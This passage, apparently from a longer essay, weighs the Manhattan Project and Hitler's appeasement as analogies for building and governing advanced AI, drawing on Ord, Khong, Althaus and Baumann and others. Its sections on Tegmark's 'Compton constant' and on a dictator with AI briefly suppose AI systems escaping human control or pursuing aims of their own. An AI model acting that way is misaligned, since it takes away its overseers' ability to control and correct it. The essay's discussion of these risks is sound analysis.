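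Ord's history supports this view for the idea of a chain reaction but not for the bomb itself. Three people thought of the chain reaction at almost the same time, and nobody could have suppressed the idea for long. All five major powers then worked on a bomb, but only the Americans finished one during the war, and Ord thinks even they would very probably have failed without British help. Secrecy may also have held Germany back. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly and had to rely on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

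The Americans also helped make the prediction come true. Spying on the British and American programmes brought the Soviet bomb forward by an estimated one to two years, and Stalin greatly expanded his programme after Hiroshima proved that such a bomb was possible. If the Americans had not built one, the Soviet Union would probably still have done so, but later and with more doubt about whether the effort would succeed.

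The argument that "someone else will do it" is more plausible for a single AI company than it was for the United States in 1942. Several companies have the staff, computers and money to build leading models, so if one stopped, the others would probably replace its work fairly soon. The same is true of a single researcher. But this doesn't show that they couldn't all stop together. Frontier AI requires enormous data centres, much as the bomb required enormous factories, so governments that agreed to halt it could inspect those sites.

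Tallarita's case for expecting superintelligence has a gap. His evidence explains why each builder continues while the others do. To show that they will all continue, he would also need evidence that they cannot reach or enforce an agreement. Some people inside the industry reject the assumption of inevitability. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged his colleagues in November 2026 to rethink it, although Meta is one of the competitors.

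### The calculation about the atmosphere

In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered theorists in Berkeley. Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before seen on earth, perhaps hot enough to fuse the nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the reaction sustained itself, the first test would burn the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

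*La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender*, a Spanish-language column in Diario Las Américas, describes how the physicists answered the question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures and showed that hot air would always lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the fire would go out. Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had set a limit of three chances in a million. Bethe replied in 1976 that she had misunderstood everything and that the number was nonsense, because ignition was impossible.

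Ord objects that wartime secrecy ruled out any external review of the physicists' calculation, and that the people doing it wanted the bomb to work. He also points to Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954. Its designers had treated one form of lithium as almost inert, but it reacted, and the bomb exploded with about 15 megatons of energy instead of the 6 they expected. Nielsen (2026) opens *Which Future?*, a talk on the risks of superintelligence, by describing the same mistake.

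In the blog essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, which defends the physicists, Bethe agrees with an interviewer that he felt completely certain at the first test. He was right about the physics, but his certainty does not answer Ord, because the designers of Castle Bravo were presumably confident too. The fullest written analysis of atmospheric ignition is from August 1946, a year after the first test, and even that analysis recommended further study.

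The episode is poor evidence that people will build something they believe may well kill everyone, although it is often told as an example of recklessness. Before the test, the physicists had satisfied themselves that the bomb would not do this. Many of them still feared a later nuclear war, but governments could avoid that. Some AI leaders have expressed a much more extreme fear. Common Dreams quotes Altman as saying in 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would "probably" lead to the end of the world. If he meant it, he went further than the Manhattan Project's scientists did, so their example cannot show that such behaviour is normal.

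AI developers may not mean their warnings. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says the warnings can be read either as proof that the danger is serious or as an excuse to slow down a ruinously expensive race. The analogy with the atomic bomb requires the first reading, because if developers don't really fear AI, there is no need to explain why they build it.

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to repeat Compton's exercise. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. In PC Gamer, he defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. Bethe could settle Teller's fear with known physics because it involved particular nuclei, temperatures and reactions. But nobody has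 an equivalent theory of how an AI system might escape control, so any figure for the Compton constant depends heavily on judgement.

The harmless outcome in 1945 is not reassuring about AI, because the physicists stopped worrying only once they had a calculation, and AI developers have no equivalent. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* reports that opponents of regulation cite the scare about igniting the atmosphere as an example of the exotic fears that accompany every new technology.

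### Continuing without the original reason

Toward the end of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, realized that Germany had no bomb. The project was then near its largest size, and about half of its wartime spending came that year. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, only one scientist left on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British mission to deter Hitler. Before he resigned, he heard an American general say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, according to The Independent. In remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he had doubted from the beginning that his presence was justified. He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, and resigned when he learned that they had abandoned their project long before.

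In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) also gives his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would harm their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

Writers often call this momentum, a word that covers several different things. Ending the war with Japan was a new reason to build the bomb, whether or not it was a good one. Momentum in the strict sense means continuing because of what one has already spent. The clearest example is from James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason. Many of the scientists left once the war was over, while the government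 went on making bombs, so momentum seems to have been stronger in the programme than among its scientists.

Both kinds of momentum are probably stronger at AI companies. The physicists earned salaries, but when Anthropic went public in late 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, its founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, according to Common Dreams. Their curiosity is much the same as the physicists'. In the Persuasion interview, Yascha Mounk recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, alluded to Oppenheimer when he said that even people who worry about the consequences cannot resist the thrill of discovery.

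AI developers also expect the technology itself to do good, a motive that the bomb's designers mostly lacked. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, guest Malo Bourgon, who leads an AI safety institute, notes that many company leaders wrote long ago that superintelligence would be enormously good for humanity. Someone who expects it to cure diseases has a reason to keep building it even if every rival gives up.

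An open resignation can now put pressure on every AI company at once, which Rotblat had no chance to do when he left the Manhattan Project. The authorities suspected him of spying and barred him from telling his colleagues why he was going, and his departure had no visible effect on the work. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he announced on social media that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 169 million views. *Oppenheimer, Inc* (Galloway, 2026) credits the resignation with setting off a global panic and leading the heads of leading companies to call for a slowdown.

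Rotblat had one advantage over anyone in Coxon's position: he had joined because of a single enemy, and could leave when he learned that it had given up on the bomb. An AI researcher who works only from fear of rivals has several to consider, and any of them might stop and then start again in secret, so that reason for working may never disappear.

### Who decided to use it

Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small political committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the physicists not to discuss it. But in June 1945 the government asked four of them, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. They reluctantly concluded that it could not. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had been told the surrender terms and given a chance to accept them. The petition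 went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached Truman.

Responsibility was divided at every stage. The scientists could say that the politicians would decide, but by the time the politicians had to decide, the weapon already existed and had cost a great deal of money. Ord thinks it was a serious mistake to shut the scientists out, because they had thought harder than the politicians about the arms race that might follow.

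In AI companies this division is much weaker, because the person who oversees the building of a model usually also decides whether to release it. Gibbons compares this to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, since both arrangements place an enormous responsibility on one person. She does not claim that the two decisions have similar effects. A launch could kill millions within half an hour, while a released model does its harm later, when people misuse it. That leaves some room for the old excuse, since a company can blame its customers.

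All this makes Oppenheimer an odd model for the head of an AI company, although the comparison is common. Mint reports that when an interviewer brought up Oppenheimer, Altman said he did not want to show "false modesty" but called AI a collective effort by a fairly small number of brilliant people. Oppenheimer ran a laboratory under an army general and did not start the programme, raise its money or give the order to use the bomb. Altman has done a version of all three, though he is not a scientist. Galloway jokes about the difference in ownership, asking whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to Procter & Gamble. There is also a difference in power, because the head of an AI company can decide to stop, while Oppenheimer could only have resigned.

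### Which objections matter

Most published objections to the nuclear analogy concern regulation. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review into four areas: the early development of a new technology, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Only studies of early development, such as Ord's, deal mainly with how the builders behaved. Studies in the other areas draw on deterrence theory, arms control treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the licensing of power plants. There are good reasons to doubt that a similar agency for AI would work, since software is hard to detect and governments disagree about the risks. But these reasons don't help predict whether people will keep building a technology they fear.

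Hatz finds that the analogy still supplies useful concepts, warnings and policy ideas, but her selection probably contributed to this finding, since she left out works that made no recommendations for AI. She also reports serious limits. There was only one race to the first atomic bomb, the historical record may be biased, and nobody can rerun the 1940s to test other outcomes. She adds that AI may change so fast that a different part of nuclear history becomes more relevant before researchers finish studying the current one.

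Public release also matters mainly for regulation. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles giving the public a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. Once people have copied a model, a government cannot recall it, whereas it can guard a stockpile of warheads. Release has less effect on the builders' own decisions. It lets them take many small steps, each only slightly riskier than the one before, so they may never face a single test like the one in 1945. That would make it easier for them to continue.

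In *IV. The Project*, one of his 2024 Situational Awareness essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would move into a government programme, as the bomb had, once scientists and officials agreed on what was coming. At the end of 2026, private companies still controlled the leading models. This undermines using the Manhattan Project to predict who will control AI, but it does not affect the claim that people will build it.

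Private ownership weakens the idea that builders have no say over how their technology is used. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026) recounts how Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract unless the military promised not to use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain threat, and Anthropic sued, whereas Szilard could only send a petition. The blog post *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* criticises the Pentagon's threats but accepts that no military can let a contractor switch off technology it depends on. Governments may therefore not tolerate such independence for long.

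A more damaging objection is that AI is not being developed during a world war. Ord hoped in 2022 that this difference would spare AI the same kind of arms race. If only the fear of Hitler could make humane people build such a weapon, the precedent is weak evidence about peacetime. But fear of rivals continued after the war. An October 1945 editorial in *The Nation*, revisited in the magazine's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, observed that fear of a possible enemy had more political force than the more distant fear of atomic destruction. American officials have since applied the wartime language to AI. Gibbons notes that a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, and that the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. She regards this framing as one of the least examined parts of the analogy. It deserves examination because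 officials who use the name are assuming that there is an enemy and a deadline.

Hatz thinks writers have also neglected the comparison with nuclear safety. Some of the works in her review propose that AI developers, like nuclear operators, should have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed limit. This proposal is for regulators, and it has the same problem as Tegmark's constant, because nobody can yet calculate the most important risk.

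The analogy fails most clearly when people use it for reassurance. Humanity's eighty years of survival with nuclear weapons are weak evidence about a world with AI systems that act on their own, because a bomb could not launch itself. As The Nation points out, someone always had to give the order, and on a few occasions someone refused. Kluth thinks the Cold War metaphors no longer apply once AI models become players themselves.

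The Manhattan Project cannot settle whether people usually build what they fear, because everyone who studies it knows that the bomb was finished. Ord warns against basing expectations too closely on this case and suggests comparing it with the space race, wartime codebreaking, radar and the sequencing of the human genome. Those projects all succeeded, and the people behind them did not expect their work to endanger humanity. Cases in which people were afraid and stopped would be better tests. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, then resumed them under safety rules the following year. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own. The United States stayed out despite having a rival, partly because Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to the security of a country that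 already had nuclear ones. The companies and governments competing over AI think superintelligence would be far more valuable than Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were.

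## Lessons drawn from a single extreme case: Hitler and appeasement

Allied physicists built the atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first. Since then, people have drawn general rules from his career about how to treat dictators, when to negotiate, whether war can be just, and even whether parents should choose their children's genes. Anyone who worries that a ruler might misuse advanced AI is likely to picture someone like him. But Hitler was a very unusual ruler, so a rule drawn from his case may apply to few others.

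### How Munich became a rule

At Munich in September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where most of the country's three million German speakers lived. Hitler called it his last territorial demand in Europe. Six months later he occupied Prague, and in September 1939 he invaded Poland. Until then, "appeasement" had been a respectable word. In 1921 Churchill hoped for an appeasement of Europe's hatreds, according to an essay in The New Republic. Since the war it has meant giving in to a bully who will then want more.

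The policy that failed at Munich was partly a lesson from an earlier catastrophe. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992), a study of how American leaders reasoned about Vietnam, describes how British and French leaders blamed the First World War on overreaction and rigid diplomacy, and so conciliated Germany throughout the 1930s. Many Americans believed that bankers or British propaganda had tricked their country into the war in 1917, and Congress passed four neutrality acts between 1935 and 1939. After 1945, "no more Munichs" replaced both lessons. Each generation generalised from the latest disaster and recommended the opposite of what leaders had done before it.

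In 1950 President Truman compared North Korea's invasion of the South to the aggression of the 1930s and sent troops. When General Douglas MacArthur's superiors warned him that China might enter the war if he went too far north, he protested that stopping would appease the Chinese as the British had appeased Hitler. He kept going, and a Chinese army drove him back. In 1956 the British prime minister Anthony Eden, who had judged Hitler better than most people, decided that Egypt's president Nasser was following Hitler's plan when he seized the Suez Canal. Britain and France attacked Egypt and had to withdraw under American pressure.

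All these leaders assumed that concessions to an aggressor lead to a larger war. Munich is one case in which concessions failed to prevent war, but they may have failed because Hitler wanted a war of conquest whatever anyone offered him. In that case the lesson applies to rulers like Hitler, and Eden first needed to find out whether Nasser was one. Jeffrey Record, an American defence analyst, argues in *Appeasement Reconsidered* that the United States has faced no threat on the scale of Hitler's since 1945, so the analogy has almost always misled those who used it to justify force.

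Historians also disagree about what the Munich agreement did. According to The New Republic, the historian Gerhard Weinberg argues that Hitler wanted a war to destroy Czechoslovakia in 1938, and that the agreement trapped him into accepting only what he had publicly demanded. In early 1945 Hitler regretted not having fought in September 1938. If Weinberg is right, a firmer British prime minister would have brought the war forward by a year. An earlier war might have helped the Allies, or it might have hurt them, because Britain used the extra year to improve its radar and fighter aircraft. Either way, Munich is poor evidence that firmness keeps the peace, because Hitler wanted to fight.

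The New Republic further claims that every appeal to Munich in over 70 years has led to disaster. This is too strong, since Truman did save South Korea, even though MacArthur's advance into the North failed. The claim also has the same defect as the rule it opposes, because it counts only the occasions when a leader cited Munich. A fair test would include the times when governments made concessions and got what they wanted. Around 1900, for example, Britain improved its relations with the United States by giving way over Venezuela's border, a canal through Central America and the boundary of Alaska, but few people remember these concessions as appeasement because they worked.

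### War, morality and genes

Alec Ryrie, a historian of Christianity, thinks this one case has influenced much more than foreign policy. In *The Age of Hitler* (2025) he argues that the Nazis have replaced Christian teaching as the standard by which Western societies define good and evil. According to Bunk's *Should We Move on From Hitler?*, Ryrie thinks this standard leads people to pay less attention to slavery, imperialism and present-day oppression that doesn't look enough like Nazism. He thinks it also leads them to believe that they can defeat evil by force if they oppose it wholeheartedly enough. But the Second World War was unusual in ending with an unconditional surrender and a defeated country that accepted the new order.

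Bonnell (2026), in *Are we still living in the Age of Hitler?*, agrees that politicians overuse the word "appeasement" but doubts that modern morality depends so heavily on the war. Ryrie says nobody can imagine today's faith in human rights without the war. Bonnell replies that the idea of human rights goes back at least to the Enlightenment and the American and French revolutions, and that it has support from philosophy as well as from memory of the war. This is a good objection. If people had sound reasons for a rule before Hitler, the rule does not become doubtful because he is now its most famous illustration.

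Critics ask pacifists what they would do if the Nazis invaded. The question has some force as an existence proof, because a single justified war would refute the claim that war is always wrong. Christoyannopoulos (2026), in *Pacifist rejoinders to the 'Hitler question'*, answers that pacifists need not hold such an absolute view. He adds that the question usually begins in 1939, after two decades of decisions that governments could have made differently. He also observes that supporters of later wars have presented Milosevic, Saddam Hussein, Gaddafi, Assad and Putin as another Hitler. The existence proof does not help resolve those disputes, because the two sides disagree about whether the new opponent is comparable to Hitler.

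Hitler has also shaped opinion about human enhancement. His regime sterilised about 400,000 people and murdered disabled patients in the name of improving the race, and proposals to select or alter children's genes still suffer from the association. If the Nazis had justified their crimes with bad sociology instead of bad biology, people might now condemn social engineering and choose their children's genes without much worry. But the argument against letting a state decide who may have children doesn't depend on the Nazi example, because American states sterilised some 60,000 people under their own eugenic laws, starting with Indiana's in 1907. Neither the German nor the American record settles whether parents should be free to choose their children's genes.

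### Munich and Korea in the Vietnam decisions

In July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send another 100,000 soldiers to South Vietnam. Khong studied the decision to learn whether leaders really think with analogies or only use them to justify choices they have already made. He interviewed senior officials, read newly declassified documents, and counted private uses of analogies separately from public ones, since officials have less need to justify a decision in private. He concluded that analogies shaped the decision itself by helping officials define the problem, judge the stakes, find a response, and assess each option's chances of success, morality and dangers.

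Khong found that the three most important analogies were Korea, Munich, and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated France in 1954. Munich gave officials only a reason to intervene, while Korea also suggested how to do it. American troops had saved South Korea, but China had entered the war when they pushed into the North. Khong thinks this explains why Johnson sent a large army to defend South Vietnam but limited his attacks on North Vietnam. Such a specific choice would be hard to explain if officials had used history only for show.

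The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* for 21 July 1965 records all three comparisons. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked whether the Vietcong guerrillas would avoid battle as they had against the French. He argued that America could not win and showed Johnson a chart relating casualties in Korea to public support for that war. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, then said that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war, and compared the situation to "our indolence at Munich".

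Khong describes Lodge's remark as the coup de grâce to Ball's case, but the notes suggest that Ball had already lost the argument. Johnson had said that morning that defeat seemed more dangerous than risking more troops. Before Lodge spoke, two other advisers had rejected withdrawal because they thought it would destroy faith in American commitments. After making the remark, Lodge immediately turned to Vietnam's seaports. Johnson later recalled thinking that if he left Vietnam he would be doing exactly what Chamberlain had done. That recollection is better evidence that Munich influenced him, although by then the war was lost and he had reason to justify his decisions.

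It is clearer that the officials used the analogy badly. Czechoslovakia in 1938 had a working democracy and a well-equipped army. In the meeting where he invoked Munich, Lodge also said that South Vietnam had no tradition of national government and that nobody should take its current government seriously. This was one of the most important differences between the two cases, but he did not connect it with his analogy.

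### What experiments have found

Nobody can test how the decisions of 1965 would have gone without the memory of Munich, but psychologists can give people the same problem with different reminders of the past. Thomas Gilovich reported three such studies in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In two of them, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

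In the third study, 42 political science undergraduates advised the United States on an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small neighbour. One version alluded to the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and officials holding their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Another alluded to Vietnam, with refugees fleeing in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall (Rusk was Johnson's secretary of state). These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students who read the first version recommended more forceful intervention.

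Presidents can make the same mistake. Khong recounts that during the First World War, Woodrow Wilson feared a conflict with Britain over shipping. Wilson noted that he and James Madison, who had led the country into the War of 1812, were the only Princeton men to become president.

Forty-two students are a small sample, and later experiments have found weaker effects. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) tested two opposite lessons from the same war. Participants read that either the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich had helped to cause the Second World War. They then read an invented news article that described American policy toward Iran's nuclear programme as uncompromising or conciliatory, and estimated how Iran would behave over the next five years. If the lessons mattered, participants would expect worse results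 when American policy repeated the mistake they had just read about.

In the first study, of 132 mostly Belgian students, participants were less hopeful that Iran would behave well when the policy repeated the mistake. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher numbers meant more hope, the average was about −12 when the policy repeated the mistake and about 0 when it did not. In a replication with 392 British adults, the two averages differed by only about one point. Across the four experiments by Ghilani and colleagues, the effect was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, though it was about a quarter of a standard deviation among people who knew relatively little about the current situation.

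A leader who cites history can also win some public support. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. When an imaginary president justified a policy with a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked equally well. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), by Anil Menon and three co-authors, tested real speeches in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, invoked the history of the country he was addressing. The speeches stirred emotions in all four countries studied but increased support for aid only in Israel.

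Analogies could still have a strong influence on governments despite these results. The participants had nothing at stake, and many already had opinions about Iran or Ukraine. Johnson's advisers, by contrast, had lived through the 1930s and had to act quickly on poor information. The experiments do suggest that analogies are most likely to mislead people who know the historical case well but know little about the new one, which includes most people who reason from Hitler to AI.

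### The twentieth century without Hitler

If Hitler had died in the First World War and nobody else had led Germany into a war of conquest, people would probably think well of appeasement. They might trust negotiation, democracy and international institutions too much, and a ruthless totalitarian state might take them by surprise. They might see little wrong with eugenics. But without a wartime race against Germany, they might have been more cautious about building nuclear weapons.

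These people would study the same human nature as we do, and much the same political institutions, but they would reach different conclusions about both because Hitler was missing from their history. We can test any lesson of the 1930s by asking whether the evidence would still support it without him. Stalin's famine and terror would be enough to support the rule that nobody should hold unlimited power, but there would probably be too little evidence for the rule that governments should never make concessions to a dictator.

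It is tempting to conclude that Hitler was a freak and that we should give his case less weight. There is a Bayesian reply, which says that the more exceptional he was, the more we should fear another ruler like him. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of the Second World War in any given century is 0.5, and that the chance of an extreme dictator is 0.4. The overall chance of catastrophe is an average of the chances with and without such a dictator, weighted by how likely each situation is:

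0.5 = 0.4 × (chance with a dictator) + 0.6 × (chance without one)

Someone who thinks that a great war was likely anyway might put the chance of war without a dictator at 0.4. The chance of war with a dictator must then be (0.5 − 0.24) / 0.4, or 0.65. Someone who thinks that Hitler made most of the difference might put the chance without a dictator at 0.2, which raises the chance with a dictator to 0.95. If we attribute less of the risk to ordinary politics, we have to attribute more of it to extreme dictators, and we should be more careful about any situation in which one might gain power.

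The obvious objection is that this argument removes a cause of catastrophes while assuming that they remain just as common. If Hitler caused the war, a century without him should be more peaceful. That is true of the imagined century, but the Bayesian argument is about the actual one, in which we observed a catastrophe. The thought experiment only helps us decide how much of the risk to attribute to dictators.

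A more serious objection is that one century does not fix the figure of 0.5. Suppose someone starts with no idea how common such catastrophes are and treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After observing one century that contained a catastrophe, they could say with 95% confidence only that the rate lies between about 0.16 and 0.99. The choice within that range makes a large difference to the result:

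| Overall chance of catastrophe | Chance without an extreme dictator | Chance with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

The last two rows assume the same danger in a century without an extreme dictator, but the danger from a dictator is more than twice as high in one row as in the other. Someone who decides that the catastrophe required Hitler also has a reason to lower the overall figure, because their only example now looks more like bad luck. They can't keep that figure at 0.5 if they put the chance without a dictator below one in six, because the chance with one would then have to be greater than 1.

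The Bayesian argument is right that extreme dictators make catastrophes more likely, but it can't show how much more likely. To estimate that, we need to compare many countries and periods, including those in which a cruel ruler took power and no great war followed.

### How to learn from one case

A single case can still be useful. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz asked how organisations can learn from events that are too rare to count, such as wars and major accidents. They treated what happened as one draw from a range of things that could have happened. An organisation can learn about the rest of the range by studying the event in much more detail, from several points of view, and by studying events that nearly happened. Airlines, for example, have many more near-collisions than collisions. Even near-collisions are ambiguous,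 since each one is evidence both that a collision could happen and that pilots can avoid it.

Hitler's career provides a great deal of evidence, but all of it concerns one man and one state. In 1933 conservative politicians helped make him chancellor because they thought they could control him. In November 1939 he left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded beside where he had been speaking. In 1941, after public protests, his regime officially halted its programme of gassing disabled patients, though doctors went on killing patients by other means. These episodes show how allies can misjudge a dangerous man, how much can depend on luck, and how even a brutal regime can react to public anger. Studying more such episodes would teach historians more about Hitler, but not necessarily about dictators in general.

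March, Sproull and Tamuz also warn that a lesson can be widely shared without being correct. Members of an organisation may need to agree on what happened so that they can act together, and a simple story makes agreement easier. The Munich analogy owes much of its success to this simplicity. When Lodge used it in Johnson's cabinet room, everyone understood him without asking whether he was right.

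Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before deciding what to do, officials should separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. They should then write down the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) explains that this advice aims to improve how policymakers use analogies because they will use them whatever anyone tells them. It also suggests asking what new evidence would make the analogy implausible.

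If Lodge had used Neustadt and May's lists, he would have had to put his own remarks about South Vietnam's government next to his remark about Munich. But, as with the conquest of Mexico, only a causal account can show which entries matter. It also helps to consider several cases. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy worried about repeating the mistakes of 1914 and carrying out a Pearl Harbor in reverse, and Khong thinks both comparisons helped him choose a blockade over an air strike. These analogies served as warnings against acting too quickly, so they would have done relatively little harm if they had been wrong.

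### If Hitler had had advanced AI

People sometimes express their fear of AI in the wrong hands by asking what would have happened if Hitler had had it. Under Neustadt and May's procedure, the first step is to list how his situation resembles that of a future dictator with advanced AI, and how the two differ:

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| The ruler wants conquest or extermination | Hitler needed millions of people to carry out his orders, while AI might replace many of them |
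| He controls a powerful modern state | Several states now have nuclear weapons, and none did in 1939 |
| Other governments are unsure of his aims | His rivals would probably have advanced AI too |
| His allies think they can restrain him | An AI system might refuse his orders or have aims of its own |

We know what Hitler wanted and that he lost. It is less clear how much his defeat was due to his enemies having more people and factories, and how much to his own decisions, such as declaring war on the United States in December 1941. AI might not have solved whichever problem was decisive. It might have helped German factories produce more weapons, but it could have corrected his judgement only if he had listened to it, and he often overruled his generals.

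People who ask what Hitler could have done with AI usually assume that only he would have had it. If Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin had had it as well, their advantage in resources might have mattered even more. A future dictator who had the only advanced AI would be far more dangerous than one whose rivals had equally good systems. The 1930s provide no evidence about which of these situations is more likely.

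Hitler's dependence on other people is probably the most important difference between him and a future dictator with advanced AI. Christoyannopoulos points out that the Nazis knew they could not murder millions without the cooperation of officials and much of the population, and that they reversed antisemitic policies several times in the 1930s when these alienated the public. A future dictator would face some of the same limits if even a state with advanced AI needed many willing people to run its police and army. But if a few loyal followers could run them with AI, Hitler's crimes would be a poor guide to the worst such a ruler could do.

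## Patterns drawn from many atrocities: cruel leaders and fanatical ideologies

Looking for what many atrocities have in common avoids relying on lessons from Hitler alone. David Althaus, who studies long-term risks of extreme suffering, has tried this twice, with different colleagues each time. He looked for a common factor in leaders' personalities in 2020 and in their ideologies in 2026. Both times he used the answer to judge who would be most dangerous with advanced AI.

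### Leaders with malevolent traits

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) starts from Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and describes their personalities using four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and a constant need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering. Many people have slight tendencies toward these traits, but Althaus and Baumann call someone malevolent only if at least some of the traits are very strong.

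Stalin, Mao and Hitler all seem to have been malevolent. Stalin turned on old comrades and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao enjoyed watching torture. After the attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had plotters hanged with piano wire and the hangings filmed. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Hitler loved the film. Since these men were also directly involved in the Second World War, the Holocaust, the Great Terror, the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, Althaus and Baumann think that the malevolence of autocrats correlates with the harm that occurs under them.

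Althaus and Baumann do not claim that the correlation proves a cause. Political instability or extremist ideology might matter more than the leaders' traits. The traits may also cause some of their harm through ideology, because people who have them are more likely to support political violence. Althaus and Baumann also say the evidence is fairly weak for a link between malevolent leaders and broader dangers, such as wars between great powers.

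Psychology offers limited help in understanding cruel leaders. One part of the Psychopathy Checklist, a widely used test, covers cruelty, grandiosity and manipulation, and another covers impulsiveness and poor planning. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people score high on cruelty and low on impulsiveness, because they can hide their cruelty and wait. Such people seldom end up in prisons or clinics, where psychologists could study them.

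### Judging a personality by the harm

Althaus and Baumann note in a footnote that journalists and historians may notice signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. This problem deserves more attention than they give it, because it affects much of their own evidence. Hitler's film and Stalin's torture instructions, for example, date from when these men were already in power. It is circular to infer a ruler's malevolence from his cruelty in office and then use that malevolence to explain the cruelty.

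The same problem affects Althaus and Baumann's examples of better autocrats, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew, Juan Carlos I of Spain and Kemal Atatürk. They say these men seemed more benevolent than Hitler, Mao and Stalin. Most people know Atatürk as the founder of modern Turkey, but Turkish troops killed thousands of Kurdish Alevis in the Dersim region in 1937 and 1938, while he was president. A biographer who started from those killings might describe a different personality.

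One reader of the study pointed out that dictators of many temperaments purge their officers and divide their armies to protect themselves from coups. Stalin's execution of his generals is therefore weaker evidence about his character than his killing of peasants and minor officials, who could not have overthrown him.

A better method would be to judge leaders only on what they did before they took power. Ideally the judges would read accounts with the names removed, so that they would not know who became a mass murderer and who became a reformer. Hiding the identity of anyone as famous as Hitler would be difficult, but it would be easier for the hundreds of lesser-known autocrats whom any fair comparison would have to include.

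### The cases that are missing

The main problem with inferring a cause from the worst dictators is selection on the outcome, which also weakened Miller's catalogue of takeovers. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained this problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had noticed that fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan kept their labour unions weak, and some concluded that repressing unions helped an economy grow. Geddes looked at developing countries in general and found almost no relationship. Many governments had repressed unions and presided over slow growth, but scholars trying to explain fast growth hadn't studied them.

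To find out whether malevolent traits lead to atrocities, one would need to fill in all four cells of this table:

| | Atrocity with over 100,000 deaths | No atrocity on that scale |
|---|---|---|
| Leader with malevolent traits | Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Pol Pot | Ceaușescu, Duvalier; nobody has counted the rest |
| Leader without them | Probably most of the leaders who went to war in 1914; nobody has counted the rest | Gorbachev, Juan Carlos I; nobody has counted the rest |

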